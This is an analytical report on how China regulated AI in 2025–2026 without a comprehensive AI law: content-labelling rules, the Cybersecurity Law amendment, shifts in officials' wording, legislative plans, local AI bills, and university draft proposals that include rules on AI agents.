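Since May 2025 China has kept regulating AI through ministry-level rules, a new article in the Cybersecurity Law and provisions in bills on other subjects. A comprehensive law is back on the agenda in that officials repeatedly called for one in 2026, in stronger terms than the State Council used in 2025. But neither the State Council nor the NPCSC has put an AI bill on its legislative list.

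### Rules adopted without an AI Law

Companies must label AI-generated content under rules that took effect on 1 September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration and three other agencies issued the rules in March, before the State Council dropped the draft AI Law from its 2025 legislative work plan, so they were not a replacement for the law.

Barbara Li, a lawyer at Reed Smith, summarised the rules for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Chatbots, AI writing tools and services that synthesise voices or swap faces need visible labels, and platforms must alert users when they detect or suspect AI-generated content. Zhong (2026) explains in *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* that providers must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata. Companies that break the rules risk fines, suspension or the loss of a business permit, and in severe cases criminal liability under existing statutes such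 as the Cybersecurity Law.

There is little evidence yet on how well the labels work. Zhong cites a survey by an unnamed university team that found users nearly 40 per cent more inclined to question content of unknown origin. He also cites one case in which the team helped trace a cross-border fake news story in 12 hours, compared with an average of 72 hours previously. Zhong notes that plenty of AI content in short videos and livestreams still has no label.

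Ministries have since added rules on ethics review and on AI services that imitate human interaction, according to *AI立法地方探路* (2026) in Liaowang, a weekly magazine of the state news agency. The August 2025 draft of the ethics rules would require projects that could affect health, safety, reputation or public order to get approval from an ethics committee or an outside centre. Li reports that the highest-risk uses would also need a second review by experts.

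Zeng Lin, a lawyer whom Zhong interviewed, illustrates the limits of ministry rules with the 2023 measures on generative AI, which forbid providers to infringe intellectual property when they train models. A court can use the measures to judge how much care a company should have taken, but it cannot decide a copyright claim based on them. To decide such claims, Zeng says, China needs to amend the Copyright Law and issue judicial interpretations and guiding cases.

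In August 2025 the State Council issued its main AI policy of the year, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called the "AI Plus" opinions. It aims for the use of AI agents and new smart devices to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Its passage on legislation reads 推进人工智能健康发展相关立法工作, "advance legislative work related to the healthy development of AI". This repeats the May plan's sentence with the word "related" (相关) added, and sets no deadline. If the addition is significant, it probably points more to several instruments than to a single statute.

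The NPCSC amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. The new Article 20 commits the state to supporting research on AI theory and key technologies such as algorithms, and to building up training data and computing power. It also commits the state to improving ethical norms and strengthening the monitoring, assessment and regulation of risks. *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI* (Cao, 2025) reported that Wang Xiang, a spokesman for the NPCSC's Legislative Affairs Commission, had described the draft in much the same terms.

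Article 20 is a statement of policy. Its grammatical subject throughout is "the state" (国家), and it imposes no duties on companies and sets no penalties. Zhi Zhenfeng, the Academy of Social Sciences scholar, told Legal Daily that the amendment provides a solid legal basis for trustworthy and controllable AI. That seems overstated, although the article may give ministry rules on AI a slightly firmer basis in higher law. The amendment's higher fines for network security failures will probably matter more to AI companies, because they apply to them as network operators.

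The NPCSC took up a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law on 25 August 2026 that includes a chapter on autonomous vehicles. According to the *People's Daily*, the draft would require a self-driving car to pass a test of its compliance with traffic rules and be registered before using the roads. The manufacturer or importer would be responsible for the car's traffic violations, and would have to protect it from cyberattack and avoid exaggerating what it can do. The draft would also forbid platform companies to use algorithms to push their workers into breaking traffic rules. Lawmakers had not passed the bill by the end of their next session, in November.

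### How officials' wording changed during 2026

In February 2026, Premier Li Qiang asked for better AI laws, policies, standards and ethical guidelines, according to gov.cn, the central government's website. In its annual work report on 9 March, the NPCSC promised to "strengthen research" on AI legislation, as translated in Xinhua's *Top legislature supports reform, development through quality legislation* (2026). It had made a similar promise a year earlier. In the 2026 report, the NPCSC was firmer about cross-border corruption, saying it would make a law, which it passed that November.

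Xu Anbiao, a member of the NPCSC, told the Chinese-language Global Times (2026) that AI legislation was a global problem and that lawmakers had to balance regulation against protection. Three days after the work report, Justice Minister He Rong said that China would speed up research on legislation for AI and the low-altitude economy, according to Xinhua's *Minister: China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). The Justice Ministry manages the State Council's legislative plan, so the minister's statement was a fair guide to what the plan would contain.

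The plan came out on 11 May and was stronger than either statement. The State Council wrote that it would 加快推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法, "accelerate comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI". Compared with the sentence in the 2025 plan, this one added "accelerate" (加快) and "comprehensive" (综合性) and removed the word "work" (工作). Any one of these changes could be stylistic, but all three make the sentence stronger. The 2025 wording had also left open whether the legislation could be a collection of short rules, which would not normally count as "comprehensive".

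The State Council then promised faster work on a second group of rules. These cover important uses of AI and what all AI systems depend on, including data, computing power, algorithms, property rights and the security of networks and supply chains. It therefore intends to continue with specific rules while it works on a general law, much as Wang Hongyu had recommended in 2024, but it did not say which would come first.

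The NPCSC released its own plan on the same day, and its wording on AI was nearly the same as in 2025. The *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026) lists AI last of four subjects after the named backup projects, following tax, agriculture and online violence. "Relevant parties" are to press ahead with research and drafting, and the NPCSC will schedule a review "as circumstances permit" (视情安排审议). The NPCSC last revised this plan on 20 April, three weeks before the State Council's came out. Timing is unlikely to explain the difference in tone, since the two bodies coordinate their plans.

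The justice ministry's wording was also slightly more cautious than the plan's. On 27 May, Vice-Minister Wu Zeng listed comprehensive AI legislation among the year's tasks but said the government would "accelerate research on and advance" it, according to Huanqiu. Wu used plainer verbs for other projects, saying for example that the government would "formulate" regulations on a unified national market.

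ITHome's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reports in its headline that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) would speed up the "AI Law", giving the law's title in full. This would be important if accurate, but the remarks quoted below the headline, made by the spokesman Jiang Yi on 31 July, concern risk monitoring and the effects of AI on jobs and the economy. The headline writer may well have shortened a longer phrase, so this is poor evidence that the government has gone back to the old title.

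Two powerful bodies called for a law within two weeks of each other in the autumn. On 23 October the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the Party body above the internet regulator, issued a five-year plan for digital development. In the passage quoted by Beijing News, the commission promised to advance "foundational" laws on AI, the digital economy, telecommunications, cybercrime and online violence, but only to strengthen research on driverless vehicles and the low-altitude economy. The justice ministry had mentioned AI and the low-altitude economy together in the spring, so AI appeared to have moved ahead by October, at least in the commission's view.

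On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the NDRC's innovation and high-technology department, said China would accelerate "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation to build the main framework of an AI legal system, Caixin reported. The legislation would draw on a systematic review of China's experience in governing AI. Wang also repeated the promise of rules on data, computing power and algorithms.

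| Date in 2026 | Speaker or document | Wording on AI legislation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 March | NPCSC work report | 加强……立法研究 ("strengthen research on legislation") |
| 12 March | He Rong, justice minister | Accelerate research on legislation |
| 11 May | State Council plan | 加快推进……综合性立法 ("accelerate comprehensive legislation") |
| 11 May | NPCSC plan | 抓紧开展调研和起草工作 ("press ahead with research and drafting") |
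| 27 May | Wu Zeng, vice-minister of justice | 加快研究推进……综合性立法 ("accelerate research on and advance comprehensive legislation") |
| 23 October | Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission | 推进……基础性立法 ("advance foundational legislation") |
| 3 November | Wang Ruomeng, NDRC | 加快推进……基础性综合性立法 ("accelerate foundational, comprehensive legislation") |

The government and the Party's internet commission used the strongest wording, and the legislature used the weakest. Nobody on the list gave a date or named a drafter. Wang Ruomeng's two adjectives also appear in Article 57 of the Legislation Law, which covers drafting by the legislature's own bodies. But both words are very common in official Chinese, so the match is weak evidence of a plan to have those bodies draft the law.

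### There is still no AI bill in the annex

The stronger wording is only in the main text of the State Council's 2026 plan. The annex, as translated by China IP Law Update, schedules 14 bills and lists 28 more as preparatory, and none of them is about AI. No regulation in the annex has AI in its title either. The nearest entries are a revision of the rules on internet information services and a preparatory revision of the regulations implementing the Copyright Law. The draft AI Law therefore has the same formal status as in 2025, one step below its status in 2023 and 2024, when it was a preparatory bill.

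The annex is an imperfect guide to what happens next. He Rong said in March that China would introduce regulations on airspace management during the year, but two months later the State Council listed them only as preparatory. The NPCSC listed the Lawyers Law amendment as a backup project, yet Xinhua reported that lawmakers were reviewing it by August, although the State Council had scheduled that bill.

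Online violence is a closer comparison because it has the same formal status as AI. The NPCSC's 2026 plan lists it immediately before AI, with the same instruction to research and draft, and the State Council's annex does not contain a bill on it. Yet on 29 July the Cyberspace Administration published a draft law against cyberbullying, including abuse carried out with AI, according to AsiaOne's *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse* (2026). This was less than three months after the plans came out.

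Officials could likewise publish a draft AI Law at short notice without first adding the bill to a list. But because a regulator can evidently release a draft well before the NPCSC considers it, the lack of any official AI draft is slightly stronger evidence that the text is not ready. A cyberbullying law is also much easier to write than an AI law, since it deals with one kind of harm and the internet regulator is the obvious body to draft it. The justice ministry, the NDRC and the internet commission have all spoken publicly about the AI Law, and it isn't clear which of them is in charge.

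The 2026 legislative plans of the State Council and the NPCSC both include an open category for laws needed to develop "new productive forces" (新质生产力), an official term for growth driven by advanced technology. An AI bill would fit there if the leadership wanted one quickly. No such bill had appeared by the time the NPCSC closed its session on 6 November. Lawmakers passed several other laws that day and ratified an agreement on founding a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, Xinhua reported.

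### What kind of law scholars expect

In July 2026 Legal Daily asked two scholars how China should approach the law that the State Council had just called for. One of them, Zhi Zhenfeng, said that China's path was to legislate field by field first and write a unified AI law "when conditions are ripe". Zhi argued that short rules had already dealt with practical problems, that AI is used so differently across industries that a general law might end up as empty principles, and that court cases and local experiments would supply material for a later national law.

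Zhi says lawmakers should understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how the current rules are working before they pass a unified law. This test is hard to apply. Understanding is a matter of degree, so an official who wanted to wait could always say that lawmakers did not yet know enough. Zhi also named priorities for the next three to five years, including the flow of data and computing power, and legal liability. A unified law could cover several of these, but Zhi did not list passing one among the priorities.

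Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, wants the law to concentrate on a framework with two parts. An "issue framework" would require or encourage everyone in the industry to attend to certain social values and interests. A "governance framework" would settle who decides what, and by which procedures. Dai also wants clear ways for companies to comply, room for trial and error as long as minimum safety requirements are met, and measures to protect society so that the public keeps its trust in AI.

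Dai's second part largely answers Zhi's worry about empty principles, because a law that divides authority between regulators has practical effects even with few detailed rules. Ministries are also most likely to disagree about this part.

Local governments are already running the experiments that Zhi described. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first local AI regulations in 2022, and Liaowang found a much larger wave in 2026. Jiangsu province and the cities of Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had bills at first reading, Guangzhou was approaching a third, and Guangdong and Hangzhou had published drafts for comment. Most aim mainly to promote the industry, but some go beyond the national rules:

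- Jiangsu would make AI providers explain algorithmic decisions in areas such as health care, finance and justice when an affected person asks.
- Hangzhou would act against employers who use AI as a pretext for dismissing staff or avoiding their labour obligations.
- Nanjing and Hangzhou would allow limited trials of new technology whose risks are still uncertain.

Zhang Linghan told the magazine that these bills were exploratory steps toward national legislation. But local officials and experts told Liaowang that liability, citizens' rights and regulation across regions still need national law.

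The newest scholars' draft covers some of those questions. In October 2026, Zhejiang University's law school and three research institutes released version 1.0 of an expert proposal for an AI law. According to Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026), it deals with training on artists' work without permission, liability for a language model's errors, and help for victims of face-swapped videos. Scholars told Caixin that it also tries to address companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch, and the burden on small firms.

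The university published version 2.0 on 7 November, with rules for AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user. Yang (2026), in *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版*, reports that under these rules an agent could do only what its task requires and would need new permission to go further. If a user asked it to compare the prices of two restaurants, it could not place an order. An agent would need either human confirmation or limits the user had set beforehand to transfer money, delete important data or take other actions that are hard to undo.

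The proposal separates three kinds of permission. A user who gives an agent a task has not necessarily authorised it to make contracts in the user's name, and has not obtained a platform's consent to the agent's access. Platforms that already open an interface to some agents could not exclude a rival's agent merely because it competes with them, but they could set reasonable conditions on security, capacity and cost. The drafters leave open what happens when a platform offers no interface and an agent operates it by reading the screen and simulating clicks.

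The agent would have no legal personality. If something went wrong, the model's developer, the agent's provider and the operators of any tools would each be liable according to their fault, their control over the relevant step and their contribution to the damage. A user could complain to the company that provided the service without first finding out which model had failed. Whoever held the relevant records would normally have to answer a justified request within 15 working days.

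This is much more detailed than the framework Dai has in mind. The drafters published a second version within weeks of the first to deal with agents, which shows why officials might hesitate to put such detail into a statute.
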